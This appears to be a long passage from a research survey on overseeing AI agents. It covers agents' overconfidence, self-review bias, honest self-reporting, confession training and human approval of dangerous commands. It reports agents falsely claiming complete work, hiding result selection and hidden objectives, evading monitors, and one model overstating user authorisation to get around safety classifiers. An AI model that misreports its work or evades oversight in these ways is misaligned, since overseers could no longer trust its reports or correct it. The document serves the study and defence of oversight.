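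An agent's confidence estimates can be well calibrated without distinguishing its successes from its failures, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two agents each complete 30 of 100 tasks. The first gives every task a 30% chance of success. It is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a reviewer choose which work to inspect. The second gives 90% to the 30 tasks that succeed and 70% to the 70 that fail. It is badly overconfident, with an average estimate of 76%, yet a reviewer who checked everything below 80% would find every failure. Overconfidence like this is fairly easy to correct by comparing past estimates with results and adjusting. Adjusting the first agent's estimates would not help the reviewer, because every task would still have the same estimate.

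Real agents tend to be overconfident and bad at telling their failures from their successes. Kaddour and colleagues found that other models shared GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence about finished code. Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success when 22% of its attempts had succeeded, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when 27% had. The estimates were also barely better than guesses at picking out the failures, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.58.

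Fresh copies of the models made these estimates, so self-attribution bias can't explain them. Favouritism doesn't explain them either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than another model's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and the models were overconfident in every combination. It seems the models often couldn't tell whether the code worked. Seeing a plausible patch could even make an estimate less accurate. On one task where the patch failed, a model that had seen only the problem gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, while a model that had seen the patch was reassured by it and gave 82%.

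Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, rather than to say whether the patch was correct, helped somewhat. In one case, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a one-line change to a library catalogue was correct. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later step would drop the new field, and estimated 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount whether or not the patch worked, so it didn't help the model distinguish working patches from failing ones. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell further on the patches that failed, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

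Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also report that every model they tested was overconfident, and that several became more overconfident as a task went on. Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although Claude models did improve. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their estimates of success. This suggests that an agent that fails to ask for help may be applying a sensible rule to an inflated estimate of its chance of success.

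The gap between predicted and actual success is larger in small models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41 points. The models' estimates were lower on the harder of two task sets, but they fell less than the actual success rates did.

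Models also give flattering predictions of their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about a generic AI agent. On six tests of harmful behaviour, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for the generic agent, and they predicted higher capability scores for themselves. Their predictions about the generic agent were at least as accurate a forecast of their own behaviour as their predictions about themselves. An administrator who wants a model's view of what could go wrong may therefore do better to ask it what a generic agent would do than what it would do itself.

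Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates, within limits. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state its confidence at each step of text-based games and simulated shopping tasks, and rewarded it when that confidence matched the eventual result. AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a simple formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79–0.86, matching or beating the trained model in two of the three environments.

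In another experiment with live tasks, the trained model could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A company could use predictions of failure to decide which tasks to give the agent, but checking a particular action depends more on detecting whether the current attempt is going wrong.

### Tests on models released since mid-2026

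*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten newer coding models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026. Each model reviewed faulty implementations that it and the other nine had submitted as finished. For each faulty implementation, it also reviewed a correct one of the same request by the same author. The reviewer worked in a fresh context, was not told which model had written the code, and could write and run its own tests. Hidden tests from the original projects determined which implementations were correct.

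The reviewers were right 53% of the time. They went wrong in different ways:

| Reviewer | Faulty code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten, but it still accepted about three-quarters of the faulty code. GPT-6 Astra caught more of the faulty code because it rejected a lot of code, correct or not. If a company used Astra to decide what a person should review, that person would have to review more than half of the correct code.

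These results are far worse than the AUROC of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in a fresh context, even though the models are newer. Much of the difference is probably because the errors were harder to spot. An agent in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment submitted its work only when it believed it was finished, usually after its own tests had passed, so it had already fixed the more obvious mistakes. The remaining errors are the ones a second check would have to catch in practice. The 0.99 may reflect how easy the faulty patches were to spot more than what a fresh context can achieve. A LessWrong commenter on the earlier paper, *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, also wondered about its scores, since most models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

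The reviewers were also more lenient with their own code, although nobody told them it was theirs. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those written by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others. In the LessWrong discussion, Khullar and colleagues had reported minimal such leniency in a fresh context.

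This could result from repeated misreadings rather than favouritism. A model's own faulty implementations all come from requests it got wrong, while another model's may come from requests the reviewer would have handled correctly. A reviewer that misread the specification when writing the code may well misread it the same way when reviewing the code. The GPT models also rejected their own correct code less often than other models' correct code, which fits this explanation because code based on the reviewer's own reading of a request will look right to it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. It also didn't compare a fresh review with one in the original conversation, so it doesn't show how strong self-attribution bias is in the newest models.

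Cuadron and Gupta measured whether code met a specification. They used Python projects that were often small, with specifications written by models. An agent might find it easier to recognise that a command deletes shared files than to find a subtle bug. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a second check by the same kind of model as proof that work is sound.

### What a fresh context can cure

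A fresh context works best against an agent's bias towards its own work, because it removes the conversational cue that seems to cause the bias. There is less evidence that it helps in everyday reviewing. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 errors planted in code, documents and presentation scripts. It found 27% of them when reviewing in a fresh session and 28% in a single review in the original session. The fresh-session review raised fewer false alarms, but its overall score was not significantly better. It scored clearly higher than a second review in the original session, which mostly added false alarms.

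Song's study was small, and he excluded one set of results because he could not verify the records. He also planted the errors instead of using mistakes the model had made itself, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that such a test will understate the bias. The study does show that a fresh session can still miss nearly three-quarters of the planted errors.

When the agent lacks knowledge, a new conversation with the same model and the same facts won't supply it. A different model may know more, but its mistakes are not fully independent of the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If the missing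 fact isn't in any file, someone has to ask a person who knows it.

The details of the design matter most when the input is misleading. A fresh context helps if it leaves that input out, but not if the developer copies over the whole conversation. Leaving it out can be difficult because agents can repeat misleading input as their own ideas. In *XYEval* (2026), users gave agents misleading suggestions along with their tasks. The agents often restated a suggestion as their own hypothesis, using phrases such as "I think" or "my proposed fix", and did so more than twice as often as in runs where nobody had made the suggestion. A reviewer who sees the agent's notes but not the user's message will see the bad idea presented as the agent's own conclusion. This is one reason to withhold the agent's commentary from a monitor, as Anthropic does. But a monitor that reads the user's messages can still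 be misled when the user is mistaken.

| Why the agent approves a bad action | Does a fresh context help? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the knowledge to see the error | No, unless the new context contains new facts | Running the result, querying the server, asking someone who knows |
| It is biased towards its own work | Largely, though the same model may still share its own blind spots | A reviewer from a different developer |
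| The input that misled the action also misleads the check | Only if the new context leaves out the input and the agent's account of it | Checking the claim against an independent source |

Even a little outside information can be valuable. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents that produced computer-aided designs in a single attempt claimed success in 153 of 156 cases, and 64.1% of those claims were right. When the system required verification before an agent could claim success, silent failures almost disappeared, and the share of successful designs rose from 64.1% to 77.6%.

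Cuadron and Gupta tested an even smaller intervention. They gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the one before. Agents working alone completed 51% of the chains. When an outside checker told the agent only that its work had failed and allowed one attempt at repair, the figure rose to 59%. Starting a new conversation on the same code without that message did not help. Naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work had failed. Even when the checker wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, the completion rate fell by at most two percentage points. A user who runs the program and reports that it doesn't work can therefore give the agent information that its own review often can't.

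## Do agents report their own mistakes and misconduct truthfully?

An agent can report only the faults it has noticed, and it may not report all of those. Suppose the agent in the branch example deletes 14 branches, one of which a colleague changed yesterday. If it never looked at the dates, it reports that it "deleted 14 stale branches" without knowing that one was not stale. An agent that saw yesterday's date but left it out might give the same report.

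An agent may fail to report a mistake or misconduct because it is unaware of it, or because it knows and doesn't say so. Better information can help in the first case, but honesty training can help only in the second. The user can't tell from the report alone which case applies, and sometimes even a full record of the agent's work leaves it unclear.

In some cases, agents have fairly clearly withheld information about their own conduct. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes research agents that ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, lists "knowing fabrication" among the problems the company found by examining the model's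 internal activity.

Other cases fall in between. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) found that agents often acknowledged evidence against their own claims but still concluded that the claims weren't false. A post on the Alignment Forum, *why do models task game*, points out that a false claim of completion might come from a crude heuristic or a mistaken attempt to do what the user wanted. Researchers can avoid the question of motive by checking whether the report matches the record.

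### How often agents misreport unfinished work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' accounts of their file reviews with records of what they had read. They gave twelve models five tasks, such as auditing a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review. Every model could have read the files in full, and nothing in the set-up was broken. The researchers then searched the tool calls to see which files the agent had read, leniently counting a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

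In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. A separate model compared each final report with the coverage record and sorted the incomplete reviews by what the agent had disclosed. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so they could see what the agent missed by not reading everything.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
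|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unread and said so | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but they gave their users a reason to look further, unlike the agents that made the 409 false claims.

The table also shows that a report disclosing no gap was weak evidence of a complete review. There were 988 such reports, and even if every agent that covered all the files said so, only 366 of those reviews (37%) were complete. The rate across all reviews was 32%, so the absence of an admission raised the chance of a complete review by only five percentage points.

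Models misled in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread, it either admitted the gap (41% of such runs) or falsely claimed a complete review (59%). Grok-4.6 made a false claim in 10% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in 66%. More capable models in the same family were no more likely to disclose gaps. Requiring agents to hand part of the work to subagents (other agents that they direct) increased coverage. But when reviews were still incomplete, agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

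Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review demanding, so these rates don't describe all agent work. The rates also don't show that the agents knew they had left files unread and chose not to say so. Each agent's context contained a record of the unread files, but an agent may fail to consult that record. Smyth and colleagues also cite some evidence from ordinary use. In Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

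Agents also misreport work that they couldn't have finished. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested how 11 agents handled broken tools, missing files and requests that they could only partly fulfil. The agents often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source, then returned a confident answer without mentioning the problem.

### What developers say about their newest models

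Developers now test models for false reports before release and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety testing. One reason, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is that a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise.

OpenAI counted misleading statements in models' final reports on coding tasks, including false claims to have completed an action or verified a result. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements at four times Astra's rate. In another test, the task normally required a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to acknowledge that the tool was unavailable.

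These ratios show improvement, but an administrator can't tell from them how far to rely on Astra's reports. A fourfold improvement could mean a fall from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%. Even the underlying rates wouldn't apply to everyday work, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty. The company also ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such deception. It cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

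Anthropic reports mixed results for Mythos 5.1. The model falsely claims to have completed a task less often than earlier Claude models. But it is less honest under pressure than recent ones, and more often follows instructions to say something it knows is false if it judges the harm to be low. When answers to a coding task leaked into its working environment, it was about as likely as previous models to use them without telling the user, though much less likely than Claude Opus 5. In rare cases during internal use, it worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A person overseeing the agent who relied on such an account would have been wrong about what it was allowed to do.

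Smyth and colleagues note that developers also acknowledged the problem in earlier 2026 cards. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic warns that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### Training a model to confess

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to finish their work. If a grader sees only the final report, a convincing claim of completion can score higher than an honest account of a partial job. They did not test this, but OpenAI had given a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete.

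Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a different remedy in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). The model earns a reward for its main answer as usual, then writes a confession, a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The confession earns its own reward for honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that models trained to confess rarely failed to admit misbehaviour in the tests. That result doesn't cover false confessions, where a model admits to something it didn't do.

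Rewarding an agent's answer and its report separately is meant to make honesty the easiest option. Suppose an agent skipped a required check and its answer still earned 1 point because the grader didn't notice. If one grader scored the answer and the report together, admitting this might reduce the total to 0.3. With separate rewards, the agent keeps the 1 point whatever it confesses and can earn another for confessing honestly.

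Once honesty is no longer penalised, whether it is rewarded depends on how well the grader can recognise an honest report. Let *a* be the chance that the grader accepts a true admission as honest, and *d* the chance that it catches a false denial. If a report scores 1 point when the grader judges it honest and 0 otherwise, a true admission scores *a* on average and a false denial scores 1 − *d*. The admission therefore scores higher when *a* + *d* > 1.

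If the grader accepts 95% of true admissions and catches 60% of false denials, an admission receives an average reward of 0.95 and a denial 0.40. If the misconduct is subtler and the grader catches only 3% of false denials, a denial receives 0.97, so training favours denial. The case for expecting honest admissions is therefore strongest for faults that leave an obvious trace, such as a missing test run, and weakest for faults that a human reviewer would also struggle to find.

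Even with a perfect grader, an agent may not report a mistake it is unaware of. If an agent believes it broke an instruction with probability *q*, its expected score is *q* for admitting it and 1 − *q* for denying it, so it does best to admit the fault only when *q* is above 50%. Agents tend to overestimate their own work, so *q* will often be too low, which can lead an agent to honestly deny a fault it committed.

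A developer could lower that threshold by rewarding true admissions more. If a true admission earned 2 points, the agent would do best to confess whenever *q* was above one-third. But this also encourages false confessions. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a related difficulty in training models to give verdicts on programs. Almost no reward setting made honesty about buggy programs rise from the start without also leading the model to begin calling correct programs buggy.

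*Split Personality Training* points out that confession training, even with separate rewards, changes the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that the model uses for its normal work, so it could in theory make that work worse. Its alternative trains honest reporting into a removable set of extra weights, which is switched off while the main model works.

The separation also limits how developers can use confessions. If they lower an answer's reward whenever the model admits a fault in it, the model again has an incentive to hide faults.

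### Learning to admit errors

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used imitation rather than rewards. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, trains a model on examples of small factual mistakes followed by honest admissions. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In every example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on the resulting 770 examples.

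The researchers then tested whether the model would also be honest about having a hidden objective, a much more serious matter. In four tasks of 20 to 150 turns, they gave the model a hidden objective alongside the user's task and instructed it to keep that objective secret. In one task, it had to book every visitor on a single airline, even though that airline was far more expensive. In a control version, the model had no hidden objective. Afterward, the researchers asked the model whether it had one.

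The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and made false admissions in only 0% to 1% of control cases. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of admissions that were true and recall *R* is the share of hidden objectives the model admitted. It reaches 1 only if both are 1.

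The admissions were less complete than that score suggests. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details and asked follow-up questions. The trained model revealed 28% of the details on its worst task and all of them on its best, while the original model revealed none. The admissions also described only what the model had been told to do, so an investigator would still have to check the log to find out which flights it had booked.

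Two variations on the training help explain why it worked. When the researchers trained the model only on the admissions, without training it to make the mistakes, it revealed no details on any task. In the second variation, they used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when the training examples admitted errors that the model didn't believe were errors, but much of it returned when the examples matched the model's mistaken beliefs. These results suggest that the method teaches a model to report what it believes. That helps when an agent knows about a mistake but doesn't report it, but not when the agent is unaware of the mistake.

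Disobedience may also explain some of the admissions, because the model could confess only by disobeying an instruction to keep quiet, and the training made it less obedient in general. When its system instructions conflicted with the user's, it followed the system instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the result but wasn't the main cause. They also caution that a model might not be able to describe an objective it acquired during training, as opposed to one written in its instructions.

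After the training, the model pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before and was just as good at evading a separate monitor. The method therefore protects the user only if someone asks the question and acts on the answer.

An agent can instead report its misconduct while it works. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents at OpenAI to flag their own covert misconduct, which reduced GPT-4.1's rate of successful, undetected misconduct from 56% to 6%.

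### Why an admission is worth more than silence

An admission gives a person something to check. If the agent reports that it deleted a branch without looking at who owned it, the administrator can look up the branch, ask the owner and perhaps restore the work while a copy still exists. If the admission is false, the organisation loses only the time spent checking. Since an admission may be incomplete or wrong, the person should treat it as a reason to investigate rather than as a finding.

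When an agent confesses nothing, reviewers have no claim to check, and how far they can trust its silence depends on how often it confesses when something has gone wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sessions contain a serious fault, and the agent falsely confesses in 1% of the others. The table compares an agent that admits 20% of its faults, close to the rate at which agents disclosed their incomplete file reviews, with one that admits 90%.

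| | Admits 20% of faults | Admits 90% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| True confessions | 2 | 9 |
| False confessions | about 10 | about 10 |
| Chance that a confession is true | about 17% | about 48% |
| Chance of a fault in a silent session | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Before hearing from the agent, the administrator would put the chance of a fault at 1%. A confession from even the less candid agent raises that estimate to about 17%, while its silence hardly changes the estimate.

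An administrator can't take the second agent's silence as reassurance, because the 90% figure isn't reliable. Researchers can measure that rate only on faults they know about, usually because they planted them or told the model to misbehave. In real use, the most worrying faults are those the agent doesn't recognise and those it has learned to hide, and it is probably least likely to confess to these. The administrator also can't assume that someone else will notice, since outside evaluators rather than Anthropic's own tests caught some of the company's recent incidents.

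An organisation can inspect a random sample of the sessions in which an agent reported nothing and estimate how often such sessions contain faults. This takes many inspections when faults are rare. If reviewers find no faults in 300 such sessions, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of all sessions without a report contain a fault they would recognise.

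## How well do people catch an agent's dangerous actions?

Any design that refers an action to a person depends on *h*, the chance that the person catches the problem when asked. A large experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put that chance at 13.6%.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one routine permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

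The testers blocked the command in 143 cases and approved it in the other 910. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, a separate monitor that checks each tool call in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them (89%), including 137 of the 143 that the testers had blocked.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Because people catch less later in a session, the chance of harm must be higher for a prompt to be worth its cost. With the earlier figures of 5 dollars per prompt and a possible loss of 10,000 dollars, that threshold rises from about 0.3% early in a session to 1% after 50 or more prompts.

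Approval fatigue may explain the decline, but it can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. A company that kept its reviewers fresh would still let most of these commands through. The decline may also be partly an artefact. Anthropic doesn't report the size of each group or whether it chose the timing at random. If the timing wasn't random, testers who click quickly would have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so the late group would have contained more careless people.

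These figures also call for caution because Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published them to justify making it the default. It doesn't list the commands or give a false positive rate for either the testers or the classifier, and the 89% is hard to judge without those rates. The testers also had little at stake, and a programmer guarding their own work might read more carefully. However, people who know they are being evaluated might also be more careful than usual.

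Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it's unclear whether some people are consistently better at catching them. Perhaps one tester in seven would catch nearly every such command, and a company could look for reviewers like that. Or perhaps everyone has roughly a one-in-seven chance each time, and choosing different reviewers wouldn't help.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on).

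No independent team appears to have repeated the tester study. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that people tire of confirming actions and noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, but not of the tester study.

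### An independent experiment with everyday tasks

The closest independent evidence is an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions over a day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

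Yan compared three arrangements. One group of participants was asked to approve each action. A second saw only the 10 actions that a model referred to them, which included all 7 cases of overreach. A third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Participants | Average prompts each | Overreach prompts approved | All overreach blocked |
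|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who approved every action blocked 60% of the overreach and rejected only about 6% of the required actions, far better than Anthropic's testers did. Their tasks were easier, though. Prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, the session ended after 18 prompts, and more than a third of the proposed actions were overreach. But many of the unwanted actions were mild enough that a reasonable person might accept them. For example, 30 of the 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The 60% suggests that people catch more when they can understand what they are approving, but because of these differences it is not a direct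 correction to the 13.6%.

Seeing fewer prompts did not make people more careful. When the model filtered out routine actions, 7 of the 10 remaining prompts were overreach, yet people approved slightly more of it. Those who had set rules approved the most overreach, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the actions when asked. This last comparison is weaker than the others because these participants saw only the actions their own rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of them after the original random assignment.

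Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control. Confidence was also misleading in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), where 36 people supervised agents whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. A manager therefore can't judge overseers by how much checking they do or how confident they are.

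Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on web pages that used manipulative designs to steer their choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they were supervising an agent, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they also paid less attention to the rest of the page, which left them more exposed to manipulation outside the agent's path.

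### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. But a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most prompts concern harmless actions. Suppose two users each answer 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, and each rejects 30. Both approve 97%, even if one rejects 9 of the dangerous actions and the other rejects none. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The tester study is much stronger evidence of inattention because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

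Users' settings are clearer evidence that many people want to avoid these prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary words what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what they want without having to work out the effects of a command. In the branch example, a plan to "delete old branches from the shared server" would reveal the misunderstanding at once, while the command might show only a text pattern and a list of options.

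Some commands reveal almost nothing about what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Of 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 31 involved uninformative prompts, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

Plans also arrive less often than commands, and usually before the agent has done any work, so rejecting one wastes little. But the 39% may include safe plans that users rejected because they preferred another approach, so it doesn't measure how often people catch danger. An experiment like Anthropic's, with a dangerous step hidden in a plan, would show whether people catch more dangerous actions when they review plans than when they review commands.

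People might catch fewer dangerous actions than the rejection rate suggests, since they mostly look for other problems. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

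Permission prompts could offer some of the advantages of plans by showing an action's effects. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs (displays of which lines have changed) were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review. This is only a correlation between self-reported habits, and general carefulness may explain both. Wu and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether previewing an action's effects improves decisions.

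### Fatigue, automation bias and lapses of vigilance

Three different problems can lead someone to approve a dangerous action, and they call for different remedies.

Approval fatigue comes from repetition. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine, identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause it deliberately by wearing a reviewer down before the harmful action. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, the security chief at a financial technology company, describes how it could happen without an attacker. His company's agents can produce dozens of code changes a day for people to approve. If 99% are fine, he expects reviewers to get used to approving everything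 and miss the one they should question. His account is anecdotal, but many companies will recognize the workload.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect people's responses as early as the first prompt. An agent that asks permission has already proposed an action, and people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. This may help explain why Anthropic's testers missed so much early in their sessions, but the study can't separate it from other explanations, such as testers not understanding the command or not caring about the result.

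People also find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses operators in chemical plants and other automated industries. Citing Mackworth's experiments from 1950, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that machines must watch for rare abnormalities instead and raise an alarm. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work for months will not be watching closely.

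Requiring the operator to respond does not solve this. Plants often required operators to log readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can also click "approve" without noticing what they are approving. Bainbridge also thought people could not check in real time whether a computer was following its rules, because it weighs more factors than they can and does so faster. At best, they can judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

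The half-hour limit may not carry over exactly to AI agents. Mackworth's finding concerned displays on which little happened. An agent's dangerous actions are also rare, but they occur within a constant stream of text and commands that gives the person too much to read. The limit also matters less for short jobs. In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, the median turn (the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops) lasted about 45 seconds, and about one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

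*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend on technology, found that machines had become faster and more reliable but that the problems Bainbridge described remained.

### What experienced users do differently

People seem to trust an agent more as they use it. In its February 2026 analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

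Anthropic's favourable interpretation is that experienced users have stopped approving each routine step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Results from its own staff fit this interpretation. From August to December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On this view, experienced users have good reason to trust the agent more.

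The unfavourable interpretation is that experienced users have stopped looking for danger. They would interrupt more often even if they paid no more attention, because new users can reject an action at the prompt, while users who have turned the prompts off can object only by interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Selection could also contribute, because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

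Users' reasons for interrupting Claude provide little evidence that they are catching dangerous actions. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or changed the requirements (5%). Anthropic did not list preventing harm among the common reasons, though some corrections may have prevented it.

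Wu and colleagues' survey offers some support for both interpretations. It found that most developers (57%) watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, but 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. That share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and the survey found no sign that they used extra safeguards to compensate.

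Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported doing this more than others for six of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be sensible.

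The evidence suggests that experienced users keep supervising, but mainly to check that the agent is doing the right task. Such checks would catch a plan to clean up the wrong project, but they are much less likely to catch one destructive command during work that is otherwise going well.

### Does supervising an agent erode the skill it requires?

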